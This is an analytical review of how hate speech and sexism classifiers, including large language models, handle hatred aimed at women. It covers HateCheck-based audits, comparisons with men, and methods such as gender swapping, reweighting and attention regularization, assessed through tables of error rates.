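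Large language models raise a further difficulty because a developer can define sexism in the prompt. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tests OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on real Arabic comments that people had labelled for sexism against women. When the prompt used a gender-neutral definition, 22 of the 115 false positives that the researchers examined were criticism of men, compared with 1 of 89 when it used the annotators' own definition. Template sets that contain only words for women, such as the English and Italian ones, cannot show whether a classifier makes this mistake, because none of their sentences mention men.

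## Do classifiers miss hatred when its target is women?

Several classifiers miss hatred of women more often than hatred of other groups. One classifier from 2020 missed at least 55% of hateful sentences about women, but at most 40% of the same sentences when they were about any of six other groups. Recent large language models miss far less, but three of the four in a 2026 test still missed hatred of women clearly more often than hatred of the other groups, two of them by more than four percentage points. Neither test included men, but the few audits that do tend to find that insults to women get higher hate scores than the same insults to men.

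### HateCheck

Most of this evidence comes from *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of English test sentences. The researchers decided what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people from 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They settled on 29 "functional tests", each a batch of sentences that checks one ability. Eighteen contain hate in different forms, such as threats, slurs and misspelled insults. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "No [identity term] deserves to die" or a quotation of hate speech by someone condemning it.

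Röttger and colleagues had people check the labels, unlike the makers of earlier template sets. Five trained annotators read each of the 3,901 sentences, and at least four agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the sentences. The team dropped the other 22 sentences and everything else made from the same templates, which left 3,728.

In the test, hate speech means abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members because they belong to it. Sex is a protected characteristic, so hatred of men would count, but men are not among the seven groups the test covers.

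Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT classifiers and two commercial services, Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. They trained one BERT classifier on about 25,000 tweets labelled hateful, offensive or neither, and the other on the general abuse collection described earlier. In both collections, they counted only the tweets labelled "hateful", about one in twenty, as hate speech. The table shows the percentage of sentences each system labelled correctly, among those built from the 421 templates that exist for every group.

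| Group | BERT, hateful/offensive tweets | BERT, general abuse tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Trans people | 69.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 26.4 |
| Gay people | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.8 | 25.9 |
| Black people | 69.8 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 26.6 |
| Disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |
| Muslims | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 27.6 |
| Immigrants | 70.5 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 25.9 |

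These percentages combine missed hatred with false positives, but they still put limits on how much hatred a classifier missed. The first BERT classifier got 274 of the 421 sentences about women wrong. Only 96 of those sentences are harmless, so at least 178 of the mistakes were missed hatred, which is 55% of the 325 hateful sentences. Its next worst group was trans people, with 130 mistakes, so it missed at most 40% of the hateful sentences about them.

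By the same calculation, the second BERT classifier's miss rate for women was somewhere between 32% and 62%, which overlaps with the possible ranges for most other groups. The classifier was clearly worst on disabled people, with a miss rate of at least 52%.

The commercial services appear to treat the groups alike, though SiftNinja's figures are very weak evidence of this. A program that flagged nothing would get 22.8% right, because 22.8% of the sentences are harmless. SiftNinja caught only 9% of the hateful sentences in HateCheck, so its results were similar across groups mainly because it missed hatred of all of them.

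Perspective did much better, but a classifier can be equally accurate for two groups and still miss more hate against one of them. If Perspective missed 40 more hateful sentences about women than about Muslims but wrongly flagged 40 fewer harmless ones, its accuracy would be the same for both groups.

### Why women?

Röttger and colleagues point out that the two BERT classifiers have the same architecture but different weaknesses, which suggests that the training data matter. They did not test this further, although their other results offer clues.

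The first BERT classifier flagged 79% of neutral statements that named one of the seven groups, such as "I live with two [identity term]". For many groups, the identity term alone must often have been enough to trigger a flag. Such a classifier will catch a lot of hatred of Muslims because it flags almost anything about them. It may have been no better at distinguishing hatred from neutral statements about Muslims than about women, and the word "women" may just have triggered fewer flags. Röttger and colleagues don't give false positive rates by group, which would help to check this.

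The labels of the training tweets may explain why. The classifier flagged none of the 15 harmless sentences containing "bitch", but all 47 containing one of three words for gay people. If annotators usually labelled insults to women "offensive" and insults to gay people "hateful", the classifier would have learned to ignore insults to women.

Sobhani and colleagues apparently trained on tweets from the same collection, but counted offensive tweets as abusive. Their classifier was better at recognising abuse of women than abuse of men. The comparison group also changed, so the two results don't isolate the effect of the labels. They do show that classifiers trained on these tweets can appear either unusually good or unusually bad at recognising abuse of women.

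*MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), the successor to HateCheck, gives more support to the training-data explanation. Native speakers wrote similar tests for it in ten other languages. The researchers trained one multilingual classifier on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese data, and published its results by group for French, Italian and Mandarin. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless sentences.

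| Group | French | Italian | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 70.9 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Immigrants | 66.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Trans people | 65.4 | 67.6 | 71.0 |
| Muslims | 66.2 | 69.0 | 68.3 |
| Disabled people | 61.2 | 64.4 | 72.6 |
| Black people | 61.5 | 67.7 | 66.7 |
| Gay people | 56.4 | 68.2 | 70.3 |

The classifier's F1 scores are highest for women and immigrants in all three languages, although it had no hate speech training in French or Mandarin. Its Spanish training tweets came from a competition on detecting hate speech against these two groups. F1 reflects both missed hatred and false alarms, so the scores don't show that the classifier missed less hatred of women, but they do count against the idea that women are always the hardest group to cover.

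### Purpose-built classifiers since HateCheck

Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, compared classifiers' scores rather than whether their labels were right. They used 333 HateCheck templates that have a version for each of seven groups and contain no group-specific slurs. For each template, they subtracted the median of the seven scores from each group's score, then averaged the differences for each group. A negative average means that a classifier tends to score sentences about that group as less hateful than the same sentences about other groups.

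All five classifiers, including Perspective, had negative averages for women and disabled people, and positive averages for gay people, Black people and Muslims. Perspective's equal accuracy in the earlier test may therefore have concealed a difference, although Jigsaw may also have changed the model between 2020 and 2024.

A classifier still catches a hateful sentence if a lowered score stays above the threshold, so Jin and colleagues also measured how much hatred the classifiers caught. They switched to GPT-HateCheck, a similar test, because its sentences, written by a language model, are more realistic. The table shows the percentage of hateful sentences each classifier missed. HateBERT is a version of BERT with extra training on posts from banned Reddit communities. ToxDect is a toxicity classifier trained to be less biased, and Llama Guard 3 is Meta's safety classifier, available in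 two sizes.

| Classifier | Women | Average of the seven groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 41% | 24% | Women, 41% |
| ToxDect | 75% | 44% | Disabled people, 77% |
| Perspective | 38% | 22% | Disabled people, 45% |
| Llama Guard 3, small | 21% | 14% | Disabled people, 24% |
| Llama Guard 3, large | 17% | 8% | Immigrants, 21% |

Every classifier missed hatred of women more often than its average, but only one missed it more often than hatred of any other group. The largest and newest classifier had the lowest miss rate for women, but that rate was still twice its average.

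The sentences in this second test differ from group to group, so the identity term may not fully explain the results. Jin and colleagues found that the hateful sentences about women were among the harshest about competence but relatively mild about warmth, and that classifiers made more mistakes when stereotypes were less intense. Some hatred of women may be harder to detect because it sounds less hostile.

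The identity term seems to explain part of the gap for Perspective. Jin and colleagues subtracted the average difference they had measured for each group on the templates from Perspective's scores. This raised its scores for women, and its miss rate for them fell from 38% to 22%. The same correction lowered the large Llama Guard's miss rate only from 17% to 16%, because most of its scores were close to 0 or 1 and a small shift rarely moved one across the threshold.

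### Large language models

A developer can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a text is hateful, without training a classifier. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (Das, Pandey and Mukherjee, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 this way, with a definition of hate speech in the prompt. Among the seven groups, the model's macro F1 in English was highest for women (91.4) and lowest for Black people (83.9).

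The differences between groups must come almost entirely from false positives, not from any special ability to detect hatred of women, because GPT-3.5 detected nearly all hatred. The accuracies that Das and colleagues report for each functional test imply that it missed only about 7 of the 2,563 hateful sentences. Even if all seven were about women, that would be about 2% of the hateful sentences about them. GPT-3.5 did produce many false positives. For example, it flagged 59% of the sentences that quoted hate speech in order to condemn it.

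So a language model can nearly eliminate the gap in missed hatred, at least on HateCheck, if it flags enough text as hateful. Newer models don't necessarily do so. In September 2026, Wenchang Wang and Yue Song ran HateCheck on four models from Chinese developers for *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They asked each model for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason. Their main prompt asked the models to detect "hate_speech" but did not define the term.

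All four models had a balanced accuracy above 0.95. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful sentences a model catches and the share of harmless sentences it passes. The table shows each model's excess error for women on the hateful templates, compared with the other six groups, in percentage points. The ranges are 95% intervals, which Wang and Song calculated by repeatedly resampling the templates.

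| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess missed hatred of women | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 | 5.4 to 11.2 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 | 2.3 to 6.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 3.1 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.5 |

Hy4 missed roughly 9% of the hateful sentences about women, compared with about 1% of those about the average other group. It still caught far more of the sentences about women than the worse BERT classifier, which missed over half of them. The only other clear gap was Hy4's 2.9-point gap for immigrants.

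Balanced accuracy does not help find this problem. Thirty missed sentences about women are only 1.2% of the hateful sentences in HateCheck, so they lower Hy4's balanced accuracy by about 0.6 points. MiniMax had the lowest balanced accuracy of the models but also the smallest gap.

Hy4's interval is probably too narrow. Nine of the sentences about women that it missed were spelling variations, and Wang and Song found that when Hy4 missed a sentence, it tended to miss the misspelled version too. Resampling treats the two misses as independent, though they are closer to one piece of evidence counted twice. This double counting makes the size of the gap less certain, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of eight points.

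The gap was mostly in missed hatred, since all four models had similar false positive rates for women and for the other groups. GLM flagged harmless statements about Black people more often, but the excess shrank to 3.6 points on matched templates, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. With only 96 harmless templates, small differences could easily go unnoticed.

### The models' stated reasons

Wang and Song compared each model's explanations for its labels. Hy4 missed "I really can't stand women like you", with the explanation "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". It flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you", with the explanation "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group".

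They then searched all the reasons for wording that mentions a protected group or characteristic, and for wording that denies the sentence targets a group or describes it as personal. They counted a contrast when the reason for missing a sentence about women denied that it targeted a group or called it personal, while the reason for flagging at least one other version mentioned a protected group.

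| Model | Missed templates for women | Denied or personal, missed sentences about women | Denied or personal, same sentences about other groups | Templates with a contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 30 | 73% | 4% | 22 |
| DeepSeek | 16 | 56% | 7% | 9 |
| GLM | 6 | 67% | 6% | 4 |
| MiniMax | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Wang and Song conclude that the models apply a different definition of hate speech when the target is women, treating hostility towards them as a private matter. This is plausible, but the table is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because it compares reasons for the label "non-hateful" with reasons for the label "hateful". The explanation for a "non-hateful" label will naturally be that the sentence doesn't attack a group, whichever group it names.

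A fairer comparison is with the reasons Hy4 gave for missing hatred of another group. It missed 15 templates for immigrants, and 60% of those reasons also contained a denial or called the sentence personal, which is not very different from the 73% for women. Wang and Song report that Hy4 sometimes excused hostility to immigrants as political opinion, but their word search doesn't measure this difference in content. One of their search patterns also looks for "toward a woman" without an equivalent for most of the other groups, which could slightly inflate the figure for women.

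The reasons the models gave may not be what caused their labels, either. Wang and Song acknowledge this and treat the reasons only as the models' stated criteria. Other results in the same study suggest the models don't follow those criteria consistently. All four models labelled sentences such as "You are human garbage" and "She should be killed" as hateful, although HateCheck counts them as harmless because they attack an individual and not a group. If the models treated sentences aimed at one person as non-hateful, they should have labelled these non-hateful too.

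Some of the missed sentences are also ambiguous. "I really can't stand women like you" might express contempt for women or for one woman's behavior. GLM missed "I really am just going to murder that woman", which it called a hyperbolic expression of frustration, but it flagged the version with "that trans person" as a threat. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, but a speaker would usually have no reason to mention that a person is trans, so doing so is stronger evidence that identity is the motive. People might therefore reasonably read the two sentences differently.

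This doesn't explain every miss. Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which can hardly be about one woman. HateCheck labels each hateful sentence as aimed at a group or at individuals, so counting the misses of each kind would be easy. Wang and Song don't report these counts, and without them it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from sentences with an innocent reading.

### Does a definition help?

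The models might have missed hatred of women because the prompt did not identify sex as a protected characteristic. To test this, Wang and Song repeated the experiment using a prompt with HateCheck's definition, which lists both sex and gender identity.

With the definition, Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, while GLM's hardly changed. Wang and Song correctly conclude that the definition does not close the gap, but these results don't establish their further claim that it leaves the gap unchanged. DeepSeek missed 9 templates for women instead of 16, and the interval for the change in its excess runs from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.5. The definition could therefore have removed most of DeepSeek's gap or had no effect.

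Hy4's improvement, however, is even smaller than it seems. With the definition, Hy4 missed 13 sentences about immigrants that it had caught before. Its stated reason was that the definition did not list immigrants, though HateCheck covers them under national origin. These misses raised the average miss rate of the other six groups, which accounts for about 0.7 points of the fall in the excess for women. Hy4 missed 27 templates for women, compared with 30 before.

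A definition can therefore change what a model flags, though not always as its author intended. DeepSeek still did not flag "I really am just going to murder that woman", on the grounds that it did not target her for belonging to a protected group, but it still flagged the same threat against all six other groups.

Wang and Song describe the gap as structural because it first appeared in BERT classifiers and persists in models with very different designs. But MiniMax had almost no gap in their own tests, which is a reason for caution. They tested only four models, all from Chinese developers, with English sentences and two versions of one prompt. Das and colleagues' results also suggest that any gap in GPT-3.5 could only be very small, although Wang and Song cite another evaluation of GPT-3.5 that did find one.

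### Less direct hatred

HateCheck's sentences are short and mostly blunt, which helps explain the low miss rates of language models. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, used subtler machine-written statements from the ToxiGen collection. With an ordinary prompt, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash missed 46% of the hateful statements about women, 33% of those about Black people, and between 48% and 62% of those about Muslims, Jewish people, LGBTQ people and Mexicans.

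Women were therefore the second best covered of six groups in this test. The ranking can't be compared with HateCheck's, because each group had different statements and only about 90 of the hateful ones were about women. But a miss rate of 46% is a much bigger problem for women than the gap of a few points in HateCheck, and a test that reports only the gap would not show the miss rate.

Gajewska and colleagues also told Gemini to answer as a member of a particular group. It missed 60% of the hateful statements about women when it answered as a woman and 69% when it answered as a man. In the male role, it missed the statement "A man should be the head of the household and his word is final." This is sexist towards women but contains no female identity term, so a template test that swaps such terms could not include it.

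### Tests that include men

In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) tested OpenAI's moderation system as it was in January 2023. He combined 19 templates with 356 negative adjectives to make 6,764 sentences about each of 78 group terms. He reported the average hate score for each term and published an example of a derogatory comment that the system flagged when it was about women but not when it was about men.

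Insults to women scored clearly higher than the same insults to men. Gender accounted for about 8% of the variation in scores, so other differences between the sentences, such as the adjective, mattered much more. Rozado found similar results with other templates and with lists of 26 to 820 adjectives.

Rozado's ranking of all 78 terms also puts women below many other groups. The table shows the terms that correspond to HateCheck's groups, plus men. He did not include "immigrants".

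| Group term | Rank by average hate score |
|---|---|
| Disabled people | 1 |
| Blacks | 2 |
| Gay people | 3 |
| Transgender people | 7 |
| Muslims | 10 |
| Women | 21 |
| Men | 51 |

The system is biased in favour of women when they are compared only with men, but against them when they are compared with the other groups in HateCheck.

Rozado emphasises the first kind of comparison. He argues that the system tended to protect groups that the political left regards as disadvantaged, though he notes exceptions, such as low scores for insults to elderly and poor people. The ranking could also come from training data that contained much more hate speech about some groups than about others, and his test can't distinguish these explanations. The test sentences also have no correct labels. Rozado calls them only "potential or likely hateful comments", so a low score for a sentence about men was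 not necessarily a mistake.

More recent tests are less informative about women and men. In a 2024 audit of commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues found that female terms raised hate scores slightly and that OpenAI's system seemed the least biased overall. Differences between groups were mostly smaller on hateful sentences than on harmless ones, so female terms may have even less effect on how often the services miss hatred. The gap Rozado found may therefore have narrowed, but the two audits used different sentences and measures.

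Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven systems the same artificial sentences, each built from "all" or "some", a group and a hateful phrase. The systems included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Perspective. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's summary, *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent Detecting Hate Speech*, the systems' results were more similar for groups defined by gender, race or sexual orientation than for those defined by education or class. Similar results don't show that the systems treat women and men equally, because all seven could flag an insult to women and pass the same insult to men.

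Wang and Song's test would be a good place to add men, because most of its existing templates would work with the word "men". Suppose a model misses 9% of hateful sentences about women, 1% about each of the other six groups, and 30% about men. The first two figures are close to Hy4's, but the third is invented, because HateCheck has no sentences about men.

| Women compared with | Average miss rate of the comparison | Excess missed hatred of women |
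|---|---|---|
| The other six HateCheck groups | 1% | +8 points |
| Those six groups and men | 5.1% | +3.9 points |
| Men only | 30% | −21 points |

The model misses the same sentences about women in every row. A published gap is hard to interpret without the name of the comparison group and the miss rate for women. Whether the model should treat hatred of men and hatred of women the same way is a separate question.

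## Does training that closes the gap make the classifier better?

Closing the gap does not necessarily make the classifier better. The gap can close because the classifier makes fewer mistakes about women or because it makes more mistakes about everyone else. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* includes an extreme case, a classifier trained on the Italian misogyny tweets with a mitigation method that weights some texts more than others. Its F1 scores on the template sentences imply that it flagged all of them, so both equality differences were zero.

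### Adding harmless texts

One mitigation is to add harmless examples that the training data lack. For each identity term over-represented in toxic comments, Dixon and colleagues added harmless texts containing the term until the share of toxic texts among those with the term matched the share in the whole data set. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and their classifier was sensitive to length.

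The extra texts came from Wikipedia articles, which the researchers assumed were harmless. They checked 1,000 of them and found that 99.5% were harmless. They added 4,620 texts to the training comments. As a control, they trained another classifier with 4,620 random Wikipedia texts instead.

| | No added texts | Random texts | Texts with over-represented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPED | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
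| FNED | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| AUC on held-out comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

(The totals are probably sums over ten training runs, and *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* does reprint them divided by ten.)

The random texts did not help, so the improvement depended on which texts Dixon and colleagues added, not how many. The classifier also became slightly better at ranking the template sentences. But much of the unevenness remained, and the totals don't show how much of the improvement was for female terms.

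Nozza and colleagues applied the same method to misogyny, taking harmless tweets from the collection labelled for sexism and racism.

| Added tweets | FPED | FNED | AUC on templates | AUC on held-out tweets | Weighted bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.49 | 20.64 | 0.634 | 0.717 | 0.594 |
| Chosen by term | 9.61 | 18.65 | 0.642 | 0.705 | 0.593 |
| Random, same number | 11.44 | 26.28 | 0.640 | 0.713 | 0.591 |
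| Chosen by term and length | 8.80 | 12.42 | 0.644 | 0.700 | 0.595 |
| Random, same number | 12.18 | 26.90 | 0.638 | 0.714 | 0.586 |

Choosing tweets by term and length halved the FPED, but the classifier ranked the template sentences barely better than before. Its weighted bias score, on which higher is better, rose from 0.594 to 0.595.

Adding random tweets produced most of the reduction in FPED here, but random additions produced none in Dixon's experiment. Nozza and colleagues used a fixed threshold, which may explain the difference, since adding harmless tweets of any kind can make a classifier flag fewer tweets. The fall in FNED is better evidence that the choice of tweets mattered, because adding random tweets raised FNED.

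The mitigated classifiers missed more misogyny. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization* gives F1 scores for Nozza's models on the same templates. These scores imply that the original classifier flagged about 53% of both the misogynous and the harmless sentences, while a mitigated one flagged about 21% of the misogynous sentences and 20% of the harmless ones. These rates are hard to reconcile with the AUCs in the table, so they may not be exact. If they are roughly right, the mitigation made the classifier flag fewer sentences of both kinds without helping it recognise misogyny.

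### Swapping words, changing vectors and starting from other data

Park and colleagues tried three ways to reduce gender bias in their sexism classifiers. The first, gender swapping, adds copies of the training tweets with male and female words swapped. Each copy keeps the original label, so a harmless tweet about "my wife" produces a harmless tweet about "my husband". Female words then appear no more often in sexist tweets than male words do, so a word's gender no longer helps predict the label.

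Some of the gender-swapped copies keep the original label when it no longer fits. "Get back in the kitchen, woman" becomes "Get back in the kitchen, man", which is rude but hardly sexist. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* points out that swapping assumes the label depends only on the rest of the sentence, and that it can produce nonsense such as "He gives birth."

Another of Park's mitigations replaces the ready-made word vectors with versions from which an algorithm has removed gender stereotypes. The algorithm finds the direction in which the vectors of male and female words differ, then removes it from the vectors of words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". "Woman" and "man" still have different vectors, so a classifier can still learn that "woman" is common in sexist tweets.

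For the remaining mitigation, Park and colleagues first trained the network on the larger general abuse collection, which had produced much less biased classifiers. They then replaced the network's final layer and continued training on the sexist tweets, making smaller adjustments at each step.

The table shows the results for two of their three networks.

| Mitigation | GRU: held-out AUC | Template AUC | FPED | GRU with attention: held-out AUC | Template AUC | FPED |
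|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.254 | 0.890 | 0.631 | 0.306 |
| Vectors | 0.882 | 0.658 | 0.270 | 0.885 | 0.656 | 0.330 |
| Swapping | 0.879 | 0.657 | 0.040 | 0.879 | 0.667 | 0.098 |
| Swapping and vectors | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.027 | 0.877 | 0.689 | 0.059 |
| General data first | 0.874 | 0.761 | 0.181 | 0.874 | 0.756 | 0.212 |
| General data first and swapping | 0.862 | 0.768 | 0.095 | 0.866 | 0.814 | 0.065 |
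| All three | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.059 | 0.855 | 0.912 | 0.030 |

Swapping did the most to equalise the errors. Starting with general data did less for the gap but much more for the template AUC.

### An equal classifier and a good one

Park and colleagues call combining gender swapping with altered word vectors in the plain GRU their most effective mitigation, because it reduced the gender gap in false positives (FPED) by 89% and in false negatives (FNED) by 98%, with little loss of performance on held-out tweets. But this model's AUC on the templates was only 0.667, which means it scored a harmless sentence higher than an abusive one in about a third of the possible pairs. With all three mitigations, the GRU with attention had almost the same FPED as this model and a template AUC of 0.912.

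Park and colleagues left out the false positive rates for each gender, but these can be estimated. The estimates below assume that the scores of harmless and abusive sentences follow bell curves of equal width, and that the threshold makes the overall false positive and false negative rates equal.

| Classifier | Estimated FPR, female terms | Estimated FPR, male terms |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, no mitigation | 53% | 28% |
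| GRU, swapping and vectors | 39% | 37% |
| GRU with attention, no mitigation | 56% | 25% |
| GRU with attention, all three | 18% | 15% |

If these estimates are roughly right, the plain GRU treated the genders more equally partly by getting worse at classifying sentences about men. It still flagged nearly two in five harmless sentences about women. The GRU with attention improved for both genders, which is much more useful to a woman whose comment a site might delete.

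Some of that improvement, however, may come from the network learning to detect abuse in general rather than sexism. The abusive templates are often rude without being sexist, and training on the general abuse collection teaches the network to recognise rudeness. The held-out AUC on sexist tweets fell from 0.890 to 0.855, so the network may have become slightly worse at detecting sexism.

The result also depends on the network. With all three mitigations, Park's CNN had a template AUC of only 0.703 and an FPED of 0.095.

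*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* repeated the swapping experiment with a different network. FPED fell from 0.147 to 0.047, while the template AUC fell from 0.673 to 0.651, a change that could be due to chance. Park also found that swapping closes most of the gap but does little to help the classifier separate abusive sentences from harmless ones.

The same paper proposes weighting the tweets instead, which avoids made-up copies. Each training tweet gets the weight

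w = Q(y) / P(y | z)

where Q(y) is the share of all tweets that have its label, and P(y | z) is the share among tweets with the same identity terms. Suppose 25% of all tweets are sexist, but 60% of those with female words are. A harmless tweet with a female word then gets a weight of 0.75/0.40 = 1.9, and a sexist one gets 0.25/0.60 = 0.4. After weighting, sexist tweets make up 25% of the total for female words too.

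Weighting reduced FPED to 0.057 and raised the template AUC slightly, to 0.686, but it lowered the held-out AUC from 0.920 to 0.897. The same method also produced the Italian classifier that flagged everything, so it does not work reliably on other data.

### Why altered word vectors are unreliable

Used alone, the altered vectors increased FPED in all three of Park's networks. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* instead reports a drop in FPED from 0.147 to 0.049. But the template AUC also fell, from 0.673 to 0.624, so some of the apparent fairness may come from a weaker classifier. The researchers may also have switched to a different set of vectors rather than an altered version of the same one.

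Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argue that such methods mostly hide gender associations. After the alteration, the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflect gender, and a program can recover gender from those distances.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made the gender associations in word vectors weaker or stronger, then trained hate speech classifiers with each version. They tested the English classifiers on ten thousand tweets they had labelled by hand as aimed at men, women or neither. Across the experiments, weaker associations in the vectors did not reliably produce a smaller gender gap in the classifier.

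Even the choice between two ordinary sets of vectors could reverse a gap. With fastText, the share of flags that were correct was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than at women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower. A bias score for the vectors poorly predicts the classifier's mistakes, so developers need to test the finished classifier.

### When extra training examples cause false positives

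Another way to improve training data is to ask people to change a sexist text as little as possible so that it is no longer sexist. Training the classifier on both versions should teach it what made the original sexist.

In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained sexism classifiers with and without such edits, then tested the classifiers on tweets containing gendered words and on the HateCheck sentences about women.

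| Classifier and test | FPR without edits | FPR with edits | FNR without edits | FNR with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| BERT, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Logistic regression, tweets | 19% | 29% | 71% | 56% |
| Logistic regression, HateCheck | 32% | 60% | 65% | 32% |

The edits increased false positives and reduced missed sexism in every row. On the tweets, BERT improved overall because it missed far less sexism, and the average of its two error rates fell from 40% to 35%. On HateCheck, the additional false positives offset the reduction in missed sexism, and the average stayed at about 45%. BERT's macro F1 score on HateCheck still rose from 0.49 to 0.53, which would look like progress to anyone who did not check the false positives.

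The problem probably comes from how people edit the training examples. If someone changes "Women are terrible drivers" to "Some people are terrible drivers", the two versions differ only in whether they mention women. The classifier then learns to associate the word "women" with sexism, the association that gender swapping is meant to remove. BERT classifiers whose training data included no other kind of edit had the highest false positive rates on HateCheck. Sen and colleagues recommend mixing in other edits, such as adding a negation.

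The share of sexist texts in the training data also rose from 44% to 50%, which may have made the classifiers flag more texts. For hate speech in general, where the edits made some hateful texts harmless and some harmless texts hateful, BERT's false positive rate on HateCheck fell from 24% to 8%. Training on edited examples can evidently help, but the sexism results are a good reason to test the resulting classifier on harmless sentences about women before using it.

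### Training on the test sentences

A developer could also train a classifier on template sentences, as the winner of the Italian competition did. In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) tested how far the benefit extends. They trained BERT classifiers on real tweets and then on part of HateCheck, leaving out a different part each time.

| Left out of training | Effect on accuracy for the part left out |
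|---|---|
| One of the seven groups | Large improvement |
| One of the 29 functional tests | Smaller improvement |
| A whole class of tests, such as all those about negation | No significant change |

The improvement for a group left out of training is less impressive than it sounds, because the classifier had seen many of the same templates filled with other groups. The result for whole classes suggests that it learned much less about unfamiliar forms of hate speech.

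Macro F1 on real tweets fell significantly after the extra training. One harmless tweet used spaces between letters to ask for a scholarship. The classifier's estimated probability that it was harmless dropped from 98% to 1%, probably because every HateCheck sentence spelled that way is hateful. The training also brought improvements, such as teaching the classifier to recognise a hateful tweet calling men disgusting, although HateCheck does not cover men.

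### Changing what the model relies on

Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, removed the directions that encode gender from the internal representations of trained toxicity classifiers. In ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, the gap in false positive rates between genders fell from 0.6 points to zero. But the AUC also fell, from 0.847 to 0.524, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

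Gender swapping worked much better. It reduced ALBERT's gap to 0.1 points and left its AUC at 0.848, and the AUCs of BERT and RoBERTa rose slightly. Swapping suits toxicity detection better than sexism detection, because an insult is usually about as rude to a man as to a woman. But Elsafoury and colleagues also made the test comments by swapping, which may have favoured classifiers trained on swapped comments.

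Many mitigations need a list of identity terms and can work poorly if a term is missing. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization* tested a method that reduces the influence of 24 listed terms on BERT. With the full list, the classifier ranked a misogynous sentence above a harmless one containing the same word for women 78% of the time. Removing "woman" and "women" from the list lowered this to 69%, slightly below the 71% for BERT with no mitigation.

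The paper's own method needs no list. BERT builds its representation of each word by giving weights to the words in the sentence. The method rewards it during training for spreading these weights more evenly:

L = L_C − α Σ H

L_C is the usual penalty for wrong labels. H is the average entropy of the weights in one layer, which is higher when the weights are more even. These averages are summed over all the layers, and the constant α sets how much the sum counts. The idea is that a representation of "girl" based on the whole sentence should be less likely to trigger a flag by itself.

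This raised the 71% to 80%. The F1 scores imply that the classifier caught about 86% of misogynous template sentences, up from 75%, but still flagged about 57% of harmless ones, compared with 56% before.

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared bias-reduction methods on real comments containing gendered words. The table shows four of the six methods it tried on BERT. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

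| Mitigation | Accuracy | FPR gap between genders, in points | FNR gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Balancing toxic and harmless comments for each gender | 87.0% | 1.0 | 7.3 |
| Gender swapping | 86.7% | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| Dropout | 88.2% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Spreading attention, as above | 87.7% | 0.1 | 7.1 |

All six methods reduced the gap in missed toxicity and increased the gap in false positives, although the false-positive gap stayed at two points or less. Dropout looks best, since it narrowed the larger gap the most without lowering accuracy. The published figures give only the size of each gap, so they don't show whether the classifier missed more toxicity in comments about women or about men.

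Wang and colleagues also tried penalising the model during training when identity terms contributed strongly to its predictions. For gender, this consistently reduced the gap in missed toxicity, often with little or no loss of accuracy. But they chose the strength of the penalty separately for each measure of fairness, so the best results on different measures may come from different models.

The language model Qwen3-4B was instead given a prompt with an instruction to be fair. This reduced the gap in false positives from 1.4 to 0.4 points but increased the gap in missed toxicity from 3.7 to 5.2 points. Accuracy stayed at 79.8%.

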